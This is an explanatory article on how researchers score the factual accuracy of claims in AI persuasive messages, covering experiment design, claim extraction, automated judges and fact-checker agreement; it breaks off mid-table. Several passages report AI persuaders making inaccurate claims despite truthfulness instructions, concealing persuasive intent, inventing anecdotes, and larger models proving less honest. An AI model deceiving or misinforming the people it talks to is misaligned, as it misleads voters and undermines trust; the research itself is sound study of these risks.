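# Measuring the factual accuracy of claims in AI persuasive messages

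## What is measured, and the steps of a measurement

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds about political questions. Researchers measure the size of this effect in experiments with hundreds or thousands of people, and several teams now also measure how much of what the model told those people was true. They examine *persuasive messages*, which an AI system writes, either as a standalone text or as part of a conversation, to move a reader towards a stated position. They usually score individual *claims*, which are statements about the world that evidence could in principle support or contradict. "Rents in Leeds rose last year" is a claim, but "Rents in Leeds are a disgrace" is not, even though it may be just as persuasive.

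### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments with adults in the UK, and later studies have reused their design. Each participant draws one policy proposal at random and answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. In a similar experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked whether people supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three answers measures the participant's opinion before the conversation.

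The participant then chats with a language model, for two to ten turns in the 2025 experiments. The researchers have instructed the model, in a written prompt that participants do not normally see, to argue for a particular position and not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. Afterwards the participant answers the same three questions again.

Some of the change between a participant's first and second opinions might have happened without the persuasive conversation, because people may think more about the question or may have answered carelessly the first time. So the researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average final opinion, in percentage points, between people who talked to the persuasive AI and the control group. If the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 52,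 the effect is 10 points. The researchers also adjust for participants' opinions before the chat, which makes the estimate more precise.

Studies use different controls, so anyone comparing effects across papers has to check what the control was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, which removes any effect of simply having talked to a chatbot. The US presidential experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had no separate control group. Some participants talked to an AI arguing for Kamala Harris and the rest to one arguing for Donald Trump, so the difference between the two groups combines the effects of both. The paper's smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question did have a control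 AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use the word "control" for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without any label or warning. The 12.6 points they report for that group is a before-to-after change, not a persuasive effect in the sense above.

Within the treated group, researchers vary the model, its training or its prompt. The prompt that matters most for accuracy is the *information prompt*, which instructs the model to persuade by presenting many facts and a lot of evidence. In the wording that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reprint, the model should "cite specific studies and expert opinions" and favor a logical case over an emotional one.

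### Why anyone scores accuracy

A model could produce a ten-point persuasive effect with real census figures or with invented ones, so the effect alone does not show whether the model's claims were accurate. A model instructed to produce evidence has many opportunities to give either accurate or false information.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models, prompts and training methods that persuaded more also tended to produce a smaller share of accurate claims. This pattern is called the *persuasion–accuracy tradeoff*. Accuracy scores had been a side check, but because of this finding people now debate them as a result.

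In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both that paper and the one by Lin and colleagues, offers the explanation that lies are no more compelling than truths, but a model that needs many facts will run out of good ones. It is less clear whether newer models run out, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the information prompt on a 2026 model and found 95.7 percent of its claims accurate.

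### True claims, honest models, better-informed listeners

An accuracy figure describes claims, not the model's honesty or what the listeners ended up believing.

Honesty first. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, with the intent that the receiver accept S as true. To apply this to a model they have to find B, so they ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way and treat a consistent answer as the belief. They then put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and compare. Add the truth, T, and the possible comparisons come apart:

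- S against T is the accuracy of a claim, which persuasion researchers score.
- S against B is honesty.
- B against T is what Ren and colleagues themselves call accuracy, so their accuracy figures and those of persuasion studies are not interchangeable.

A model that repeats an outdated statistic it believes is inaccurate but honest. A model that tries to deceive may state the truth by accident if its own belief is mistaken. Accuracy and honesty differ in practice too. Among the models Ren and colleagues compared, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest.

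The transcript of a persuasive conversation contains only S, so it cannot show whether the model was honest unless somebody also elicits the model's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot see what a model takes to be true. Even so, researchers commonly treat inaccuracy as dishonesty. After checking their automated ratings, Lin and colleagues write in their supplement that the pro-Trump AI was "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris AI, although they had measured only that its statements were less accurate. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that such inaccuracies spread "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A low accuracy score is therefore poor evidence of intent, though the models may still have been dishonest,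 since a model can disobey its instructions.

Testing whether listeners end up with truer beliefs requires a different experiment, with questions that have a right answer. Support for a flat tax is neither true nor false, so a shift in support cannot make anyone more or less correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability while an AI assistant argued for an answer that was sometimes false. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and the study measured whether they moved to the view that most academic economists hold. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue both for and against conspiracy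 theories. Belief moved substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

Listeners can't score accuracy reliably either. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had "lied or made things up". A message with a high accuracy score can also leave a reader with a worse understanding of the issue than before, because its claims can all be true but picked from one side.

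### From a message to a figure

A measurement of accuracy has seven steps. The researcher chooses the unit to score, extracts the claims, has a judge rate them, validates the judge, decides what to do with claims that nobody can settle, aggregates the scores, and compares conditions. An invented example can go through all seven. A model has to argue that the (equally invented) town of Calderby should make its buses free, and it writes:

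> Free buses would transform Calderby. The council already spends £4 million a year on the service, and fares bring in only £600,000. When neighbouring Thornwick scrapped fares in 2022, passenger numbers rose by 60 percent within a year. Most drivers here say they would leave the car at home if the bus cost nothing. Scrapping fares is the fair thing to do.

**Choosing the unit.** The unit could be the whole paragraph, which a judge might give a single score of 65 out of 100. Lin and colleagues rated whole passages this way. One passage praised Trump's courage for raising a fist after being attacked. The AI judge gave it 80, commenting that the events matched its sources but the interpretation was subjective. It is hard to know whether the passage lost 20 points for a wrong fact or for an opinion the judge did not share. Scoring each claim separately removes most of this ambiguity but adds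 a step.

**Extracting the claims.** *Claim extraction* means splitting a message into separate claims and dropping anything that can't be checked, such as pure opinion. Here the first and last sentences are dropped, and the rest yields five claims, including two each from the sentences about the council and Thornwick. The number of checkable claims per message or per conversation is itself a result, called *information density*. This message has a density of five, which is high. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message.

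**Judging.** A judge gives each claim an *accuracy score*, usually from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). When there are hundreds of thousands of claims, the judge is nearly always an *automated fact-checker*, a language model, usually with web search, that rates claims in place of a person. The table below shows its scores next to those of a human fact-checker, who takes part in the next step.

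| Claim | Automated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| The council spends £4 million a year on buses | 95 | 95 |
| Fares bring in £600,000 a year | 85 | 30 |
| Thornwick scrapped bus fares in 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| Thornwick's passenger numbers then rose by 60 percent within a year | 20 | 10 |
| Most Calderby drivers say they would switch to a free bus | 50 | cannot tell |

**Validation** means comparing an automated fact-checker's ratings with human ratings of the same material. Here the two agree that Thornwick's growth figure is badly wrong (suppose the official rise was 22 percent). They disagree about fares because the automated checker found an old budget online that supports £600,000, while the human found the latest accounts, which show £1.1 million.

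That disagreement is a *missed error*, because the automated judge passed an inaccurate claim as accurate. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, in which the judge marks an accurate claim as inaccurate. This would have happened if the checker had found no web page about Thornwick's fares and scored the third claim at 10. Missed errors make a model look more accurate than it is, while false alarms make it look less accurate. In a large sample the two can cancel out, so the average looks right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

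Papers usually summarize validation with a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. Two judges can correlate perfectly even if one always scores 20 points higher. For the four claims that both judges could settle here, the correlation is 0.82, even though the automated checker missed one of the only two false claims in the set. Four claims are far too few to validate anything, but the correlation can be high despite such misses in larger samples too.

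**Deciding about unsettled claims.** No survey of Calderby's drivers exists, so the fifth claim is an *unverifiable claim*, meaning the available evidence doesn't show whether it is true or false. The automated checker gave it a score of 50. The researcher can keep this score, drop the claim, or report unverifiable claims separately, and the choice affects the number calculated in the next step.

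**Aggregating.** The *accuracy rate* is the share of claims with an accuracy score above a chosen cut-off, often 50. Three of the five claims have automated scores above 50, so the rate is 60 percent. A score of exactly 50 does not count. Without the unverifiable claim, the rate is three out of four, or 75 percent. The average of all five scores is 70. The human's verdicts would give a rate of 40 percent, or 50 percent without the unverifiable claim. In practice, the missed error stays in the published figure because researchers validate a sample of the scores and do not correct the rest.

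A study's accuracy rate also depends on how it combines conversations. Suppose three of five claims in one conversation count as accurate, and a second conversation contains a single claim, which is accurate. Pooling the claims gives four accurate out of six, or 67 percent, while averaging the two conversations' rates (60 and 100 percent) gives 80 percent.

**Comparing conditions.** Suppose the Calderby paragraph is typical of what the model writes under the information prompt, and these messages move people by 11 points. Under a storytelling prompt, the same model makes one claim per message, 90 percent of its claims are accurate, and its messages move people by 8 points. The information prompt is therefore more persuasive but has a lower accuracy rate, 60 percent against 90, which illustrates the tradeoff. Its messages also contain more accurate claims, three against an average of 0.9,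 and more inaccurate ones, two against an average of 0.1.

The comparison is fair only if the judge makes mistakes at similar rates in both conditions. It may not, because a prompt that demands new and little-known facts should produce more claims like the one about Thornwick's passengers, which are harder to look up than the facts in an ordinary story. Part of a 30-point gap could then come from the judge's mistakes.

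## Extracting claims from persuasive text

Error in an accuracy figure can come from the judge, but also from the researcher's choice of what the judge rates. The main persuasion studies chose differently. Lin and colleagues scored whole passages, while Hackenburg and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract single claims. The average claim in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments scored 77, and the average message in Lin and colleagues' sample of opening messages about the US presidential race scored 66. These averages measure different things, as some of the scored passages show.

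### What a whole-passage score contains

Lin and colleagues used a search-connected model from Perplexity as the judge. Their supplement includes selected passages with the judge's score and explanation for each.

One passage praises Kamala Harris for being open about her policies, contrasts her with Donald Trump and calls her leadership ethical. The judge gave it 0, the lowest possible score, mainly because it was "subjective and heavily biased", which made it "difficult to assess its factual accuracy". That difficulty doesn't justify a score of 0. The judge also cited criticism of Harris's record and a poll in which 47 percent of voters considered her honest, against 39 percent for Trump. The poll doesn't contradict anything in the passage, and if anything it favors Harris.

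A second pro-Harris passage, which also praises her integrity and honesty and calls her a compelling choice, scored 100. It opens with survey figures from the Pew Research Center on how Americans imagine a woman president, and the judge found those figures correct. The two passages contain much the same praise but scored at opposite ends of the scale, apparently because one also included statistics.

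Other passages lost points for what they left out. A pro-Trump passage about protecting Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programs for older people, scored 75 because it omitted his earlier openness to cuts. One about school vouchers scored 20, largely because it omitted the case against them. That passage also described a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had used a voucher to attend a private school, but the judge did not comment on whether she exists. A passage about taxing unrealized capital gains scored 95, even though the judge called it biased too.

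A whole-passage score therefore mixes factual errors, opinion, one-sidedness and omission in proportions that vary by passage, which can distort comparisons. Lin and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss policy and others to discuss the candidates' personal characteristics, and the messages about personal characteristics scored lower. Arguments about character contain more opinion, so some of that gap may come from the judge deducting points for opinion, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

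### The same passage as separate claims

Another passage in the supplement scored 25. In two sentences, the AI told a voter that Harris supports Medicare for All (a proposal to give all Americans public health insurance), that this is a significant step towards universal healthcare, that her plan may be less comprehensive than Senator Bernie Sanders's, and that it is still a move towards treating healthcare as a fundamental right. The judge objected only to the first statement. Harris had supported Medicare for All but had dropped it by her 2024 campaign, when the conversation took place.

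Someone who scored claims instead of passages might split it like this:

| Statement | Treatment | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harris supports Medicare for All | Keep | Inaccurate in 2024 |
| Medicare for All is a significant step towards universal healthcare | Borderline, because "significant" is a judgment | Accurate, if kept |
| Harris's plan is less comprehensive than Sanders's | Keep | Accurate for the plan she published in 2019 |
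| Her plan is a move towards recognizing healthcare as a fundamental right | Drop as opinion | None |

With the borderline claim, two of three claims are accurate, a rate of 67 percent. Without it the rate is 50 percent. If the extractor loses the tense and writes "Harris has supported Medicare for All", every remaining claim is accurate and the rate is 100 percent. (The supplement prints excerpts from longer messages, and some of the judge's comments refer to sentences it does not print, so the original 25 may reflect more than these two sentences.)

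Individual claims are a better unit than the whole passage for a measurement that others have to audit, provided that the extraction is sound. The list of claims shows which statement failed and why, so another researcher can recheck it or apply a different rule to the borderline case, which a single score of 25 doesn't allow. However, counting claims gives all three the same weight, so 67 percent is arguably too generous. A voter who reads this passage mainly learns where Harris stands, and that information is wrong. The two accurate claims matter little once the first is false, which is a reason to favor the low whole-passage score.

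### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

Researchers developed claim extraction to check long factual answers, and persuasion researchers later adopted it. Later work followed the method in *FActScore* (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues. A language model breaks a text, such as a short biography, into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A judge then checks whether a fixed source, such as Wikipedia, supports each one. The score is the fraction of atomic facts that the source supports. For example, "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and taught chemistry" contains three atomic facts, so if the source supports two of them, the score is 0.67.

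*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, states its three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but political arguments don't, because people dispute what the evidence supports, official sources conflict, and the whole argument often depends on one claim.

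FActScore also has no step for removing opinion. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and a similar method, SAFE, treat every claim in a text as provably true or false. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore extracts claims with a single prompt. The model receives a sentence with its surrounding context and returns either a list of claims or the answer that there are none. Human raters found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of long text.

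VeriScore's final number differs from an accuracy rate, which matters to anyone who uses the whole method and not just its extraction step. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore on GPT-5, describes the number as the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the median number across all models' answers in the same domain, and is capped at 1. If K is 10, a text with three claims, all supported, has a P of 1 and an R of 0.3, so it scores only 0.46.

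Rewarding a text for containing more claims makes sense for answers to questions, where a model could otherwise get a perfect score by saying almost nothing. In a persuasion study, it would combine accuracy and the number of claims in one score, and researchers want to measure these separately. They can do so by using only the first step, extraction, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) does before separately measuring which relevant facts a text leaves out.

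### Extraction, step by step

VeriScore's single prompt makes it hard to see where a claim got lost or changed. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a method that divides extraction into stages. These stages are a useful guide to what Hackenburg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do all at once.

Claimify first splits the text into sentences with ordinary software and keeps some neighboring sentences as context for each. This causes trouble with bullet points, which chatbots use a lot. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a report of what some company does, and only the line above the list makes clear which. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o each message whole, but their prompt did not include the earlier conversation. If the persuading model gives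 a figure in its third message and writes "that has doubled since 2010" in its fourth, GPT-4o has to guess what "that" refers to or leave the claim out.

The next stage filters out opinion. A model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, and it rewrites sentences that mix fact and opinion to keep only the verifiable part. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars" would lose the word "iconic". Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o no explicit rule about opinion. They asked for "fact-checkable claims", let the model decide what those were, and told it to skip anything "very obvious" or "extremely common knowledge". Skipping such claims is sensible in a study of persuasion, because facts people already know, such as that the UK has a parliament, rarely change their minds. It also lowers the measured accuracy rate, because these claims are nearly always true.

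Claimify then checks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. If most readers would agree on the answers from the context, the model adds them to the sentence. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This is a reasonable precaution for ordinary answers, but in a persuasive message the vague sentences may account for much of the effect. A researcher who discards them should at least report how many there were.

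Claimify then splits the remaining text into claims that make sense on their own. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that the judge can tell the model's own words from the extractor's additions. Hackenburg and colleagues also wanted to preserve context, so they told GPT-4o to keep the country, the dates, the source and any qualification, and to avoid phrases like "the proposal" or "your area".

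If an extracted claim includes its source, the judge has to check the source too. "Seventy percent of Britons support a wealth tax" is accurate if any sound poll shows it, but "A 2024 YouGov poll found that 70 percent of Britons support a wealth tax" is accurate only if that particular poll exists. The information prompt encourages more claims of the second kind, which can be wrong in more ways. An extractor that drops sources would hide invented citations and make messages written under the information prompt look more accurate than they are.

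Finally, duplicates can inflate the number of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson removed 452 repeated claims from a set of 73,681 (under one percent), but they compared only claims from the same sentence. Someone arguing a case repeats the best figure over several replies. Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt contains no rule about repeats, and GPT-4o processed one message at a time, so it could not have detected repeats across messages. A false statistic in three replies would count as three inaccurate claims and add three to the conversation's information density. *TriQua* (2026), a newer method that keeps qualifying details attached to the fact they qualify, removes duplicates before counting claims. This is the right choice for measuring how much false material a model produced, but counting every repetition might be better for measuring what listeners were exposed to.

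### How far the methods disagree

The choice of method matters because different methods find substantially different claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using the same GPT-4o model for all four. DnD splits sentences and adds context in one prompt. For the last column, three people marked which sentences contained a factual claim.

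| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Sentences without a factual claim correctly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

DnD found almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. Information density, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be closely tied to persuasion, is therefore a property of the extraction method as well as of the message, and nobody should compare densities from studies that extracted claims differently. (In their own data, GPT-4o's counts at least tracked those of human fact-checkers closely.)

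The methods also differ in whether they extract too few claims or too many. VeriScore rarely extracts a claim from a sentence of pure opinion, but it misses almost half of the verifiable details. SAFE and DnD capture most details, but they also extract "claims" from nearly every sentence that contains nothing verifiable. About one in nine of DnD's claims does not follow from the text, so the judge would be rating statements that the model never made. Claimify performs best overall in a test by its inventors, but they tested it only on informational answers and list political speeches as something still to test. Persuasive messages mix fact and opinion more thoroughly than Copilot's answers do, so error rates on them could well be higher.

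### Is "he managed the COVID response effectively" a claim?

In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript that became Lin and colleagues' paper, a referee for *Nature* raised the problem of opinion. The referee asked whether someone who argues for Trump's competence by claiming that he managed the country's COVID response effectively is making a factual claim or "a subjective argument to which fact-checking is not applicable".

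Lin and colleagues did not address the COVID example in their reply. They answered that the AI's arguments about character were "underpinned by factual claims" that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such", and they added two cases to the paper. In one, the AI argued that Trump had shown competence through tax reforms and a focus on jobs that led to substantial economic growth. The judge rated this inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend that began under President Obama. In the other, the AI cited Harris's unwavering commitment to healthcare, racial justice and immigration reform as proof of her consistency. The judge rated this inaccurate because she had changed her position on several issues. Both passages scored 25. The referee was satisfied in the next round.

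The Harris case supports the reply because "unwavering" is a claim about a record, and a documented change of position on healthcare contradicts it. The Trump case is weaker because the economy did grow, and the judge objected to who was given credit and to a selection of facts it considered biased. The two cases show that some arguments about character contain checkable claims, but not whether a bare verdict like the referee's example contains one.

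Evidence cannot support or contradict a claim that the US handled the pandemic "effectively" without a standard for what counts as effective. If the message also says that the US had a vaccine within a year, or that fewer Americans died per head than people in similar countries, an extractor should take those claims and leave out the verdict. If the message gives no such grounds, there is nothing to score. This rule excludes much of what persuades people. A message could call a widely condemned policy a triumph without lowering its accuracy score, so researchers who follow the rule should also report how much text they dropped.

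Even people who know the definition of a claim disagree about which sentences contain one. In the Claimify study, three annotators familiar with language technology labeled 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim or not. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.44 in their first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72, and 0.86 for the labels they felt confident about. Practice with shared examples evidently helps a great deal, and examples would probably help an automated extractor too. Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o included no worked examples of fact and opinion.

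### How extraction errors reach the score

Splitting text into claims too finely raises the accuracy rate. In the invented message about free buses, the sentence on Thornwick contains one true claim, about scrapping fares, and one false one, about the rise in passengers, so its accuracy rate is 50 percent. An extractor that splits more finely could produce five claims from the same sentence: Thornwick is near Calderby, its buses used to charge fares, it scrapped them in 2022, passenger numbers then rose, and the rise was 60 percent. Four of the five are true, which raises the rate to 80 percent.

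Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until one of the claims is "California exists". Researchers can detect excessive splitting by checking the number of claims per sentence and reading a sample of the claims that scored close to 100. It is especially a problem when comparing prompts, because sentences full of figures break into more claims than sentences in a story. Fine splitting could therefore raise the accuracy rate of the information prompt more than that of the others and hide part of the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff.

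An extractor can also correct a text's errors, so that the text scores high whatever the model originally wrote. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a faulty passage that an extractor turns into the correct statement that Lanny Flaherty, an actor, was born on December 18, 1949. Hackenburg and colleagues' extraction prompt has a small flaw that might encourage this, because it includes an instruction to give "your most truthful fact-check", which belongs in the later judging step.

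Lost context is harder to notice, because the resulting claim often looks fine. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith argues for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor turns this into "John Smith supports government regulations". A judge searches, finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and marks a true claim as false. An extractor can also drop the country a claim is about. Hackenburg and colleagues told their judge to check claims that mention the UK against facts for the UK, not the US, but this helps only if the extractor has kept the UK in the claim. The usual sign of lost context is a judge's explanation that discusses the wrong year, place or person.

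To measure how often missing context changes a verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson rewrote each extracted claim with as much context as possible, ran a separate search for the short and the full version, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine, though some of these changes probably reflect luck in the search rather than missing context. For 4 to 6 percent of claims, the evidence supported the full version but not the short one, as with John Smith. For 6 to 8 percent, it supported the short version but not the full one, so the missing context had made the claim easier to confirm. On balance, lost context raised the share of supported claims by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points.

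Two studies suggest that such errors are rarer and less harmful. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 (3.2 percent) made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions, also tested how such errors affect the score. It examined 120 text segments and found problems in 11, most often a slight shift in meaning. Correcting those 11 by hand and rerunning the rest of the procedure changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

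These results are reassuring about the errors that a careful reader can see. John Smith's claim would have passed both checks, since it is grammatical, faithful to the text and understandable. A reader would need a second search to discover that something was missing, which may be why the Claimify test found so many more problems. Anyone running a persuasion study could repeat that test on a few hundred claims from each condition. Better language models should reduce the visible errors, but researchers will still have to choose how finely to split a sentence and whether common knowledge counts.

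Extraction can miss claims that a passage implies but doesn't state, so the judge never checks them. One pro-Trump passage in Lin and colleagues' supplement concedes that his legal troubles have cast a shadow, notes that misinformation and personal experience can affect trust in elections, and then invites the voter to wonder whether the electoral system deserves "unwavering trust". An extractor would find a few true claims here but nothing in the last sentence, which only poses a question. Yet a reader may well conclude that the election is unreliable. A judge that sees the whole passage could in principle catch this, but the actual judge gave it a score of 90 and called it balanced and thoughtful.

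Extraction can miss invented anecdotes in a similar way. Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling prompt told the model to open with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, with "specific, emotional details". The model had to make this person up. An extractor that looks for claims with public evidence may well not count "a nurse I spoke to waited nine months for surgery" as fact-checkable. If this happens often, the storytelling prompt will keep a high accuracy rate despite the invented stories, and the information prompt will look worse by comparison. No score reveals these omissions, so someone has to read a sample of messages next to their lists of claims and write down what a listener would have taken from each message that its list does not contain.

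## Professional fact-checkers and lay crowds as judges

Researchers use automated fact-checkers to judge most of the claims a study collects, but they test those checkers against human verdicts, so the test can be no more reliable than the people giving the verdicts. These people are usually professional fact-checkers, who are expensive and disagree with each other fairly often. A cheaper option is to average the ratings of a crowd of ordinary people.

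### What a professional does with a claim

Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries about their work for *True or False*. They cite Graves, who divided a fact-check into five stages: choosing a claim, contacting whoever made it, tracing how it developed, working with experts, and explaining the verdict.

Someone who checks an AI's claims for a study does a shorter version of a professional fact-checker's work. The checker doesn't have to choose the claims, because the extraction step has already selected them, or ask the model where it got a number, because its answer is not evidence for the number. The checker still has to find sources, weigh them, choose a verdict and write down the reason.

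An old budget supports the invented Calderby message's claim about income from bus fares, but the latest accounts contradict it. The accounts outweigh the budget because they are newer and record what passengers paid, while a budget is only a plan. The verdict still takes judgment, because the message gives little more than half the true figure, which one checker might call false and another merely outdated. If the checker writes down the reason, a colleague can see which document the checker relied on and dispute that choice.

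The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* lists hard numbers among the easiest things to check. For claims without them, it recommends consulting academic experts or non-partisan bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes budgets for the US Congress. The two fact-checkers it quotes, from The Washington Post and PolitiFact, generally avoid the word "lie" because they cannot know what a speaker believes.

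Professional fact-checking is slow and expensive. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three professionals to check 207 news articles and allowed them up to 30 minutes for each article in a trial batch. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, researchers paid six professionals $10 per article. A single claim should take less time to check than an article, but checking every claim in a large study is still impractical. At ten minutes each, the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues extracted in 2025 would take one person about 39 years of full-time work, and at $10 each they would cost $4.7 million. Researchers therefore ask professionals to rate only a sample, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with two fact-checkers.

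### How often professionals agree

Facebook's software selected the articles in Allen and colleagues' study, favoring widely shared ones and ones it predicted to be misleading. Each fact-checker researched every article independently and categorized it as true, misleading, false or can't tell. The fact-checkers also rated each article on seven 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. One scale measured how unbiased the article was, so the average measures slightly more than accuracy.

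The correlation between two professionals' ratings averaged 0.62 across the three pairs and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. Two of the pairs must therefore have been close to 0.53, so two professionals agreed closely with each other and the third agreed much less with either. If only two of them had been hired, the measured correlation could have been 0.81 or 0.53, depending on which two.

All three professionals chose the same category for 102 articles, or 49 percent. Two of the three agreed on another 42 percent, and each chose a different category for the remaining 9 percent. Lin and colleagues, who later reused the ratings, count 114 articles with unanimous agreement.

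Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who choose among four categories will sometimes match by accident. *Kappa*, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Allen and colleagues' data, pairs of professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category 63 percent of the time on average. The reported kappa of 0.38 implies that they would have agreed about 41 percent of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 59.

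When the researchers discussed large disagreements with the professionals after the trial batch, they found reasoned differences of opinion, not careless work. A second panel of four experienced journalists rated the same articles with an average correlation of 0.67. Persuasion studies mostly concern politics, where agreement was lower. The first panel's correlation was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for non-political ones.

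Averaging several professionals helps a great deal. The first panel's average rating correlated at 0.81 with the second panel's average, well above the typical correlation between two individuals. A standard result in statistics, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts about this much. If k judges correlate at r on average and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings would correlate with the average of a similar new panel at

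kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.62, reliability is 0.62 with one judge, 0.77 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.87 with four. Adding a second professional improves reliability more than adding a third and fourth combined, so a researcher with a fixed budget should rarely rely on only one.

### Comparisons between fact-checking organizations

Several researchers have compared organizations instead of individuals. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one in ten statements had a verdict from both PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52 for those statements, which Lim considered much too low by the usual standards of social science. The two organizations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but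 much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. PolitiFact rates statements from "true" to "pants on fire", and the Washington Post gives them up to four Pinocchios. Across the 109 statements that both rated for severity, the correlation between their ratings was 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly about statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the Post's ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" looked random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

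Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the organizations almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false and differ only on how false it is. Their data support this less firmly than it sounds, because the Post's database contains only statements that the Post judged false or misleading. A statement that it checked and found accurate would be missing, just like one it never checked. Of the statements that PolitiFact rated half true, 35 percent were missing, compared with about 20 percent of those it rated worse. The Post may have checked some of the missing statements and found them accurate. The statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true give better evidence of agreement, since only one of the 64 appeared in the Post's database.

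The most favorable result comes from Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They used software to match articles by Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had apparently checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction.

| Why the ratings differed | Claims | Example |
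|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as "scam" and "miscaptioned" |
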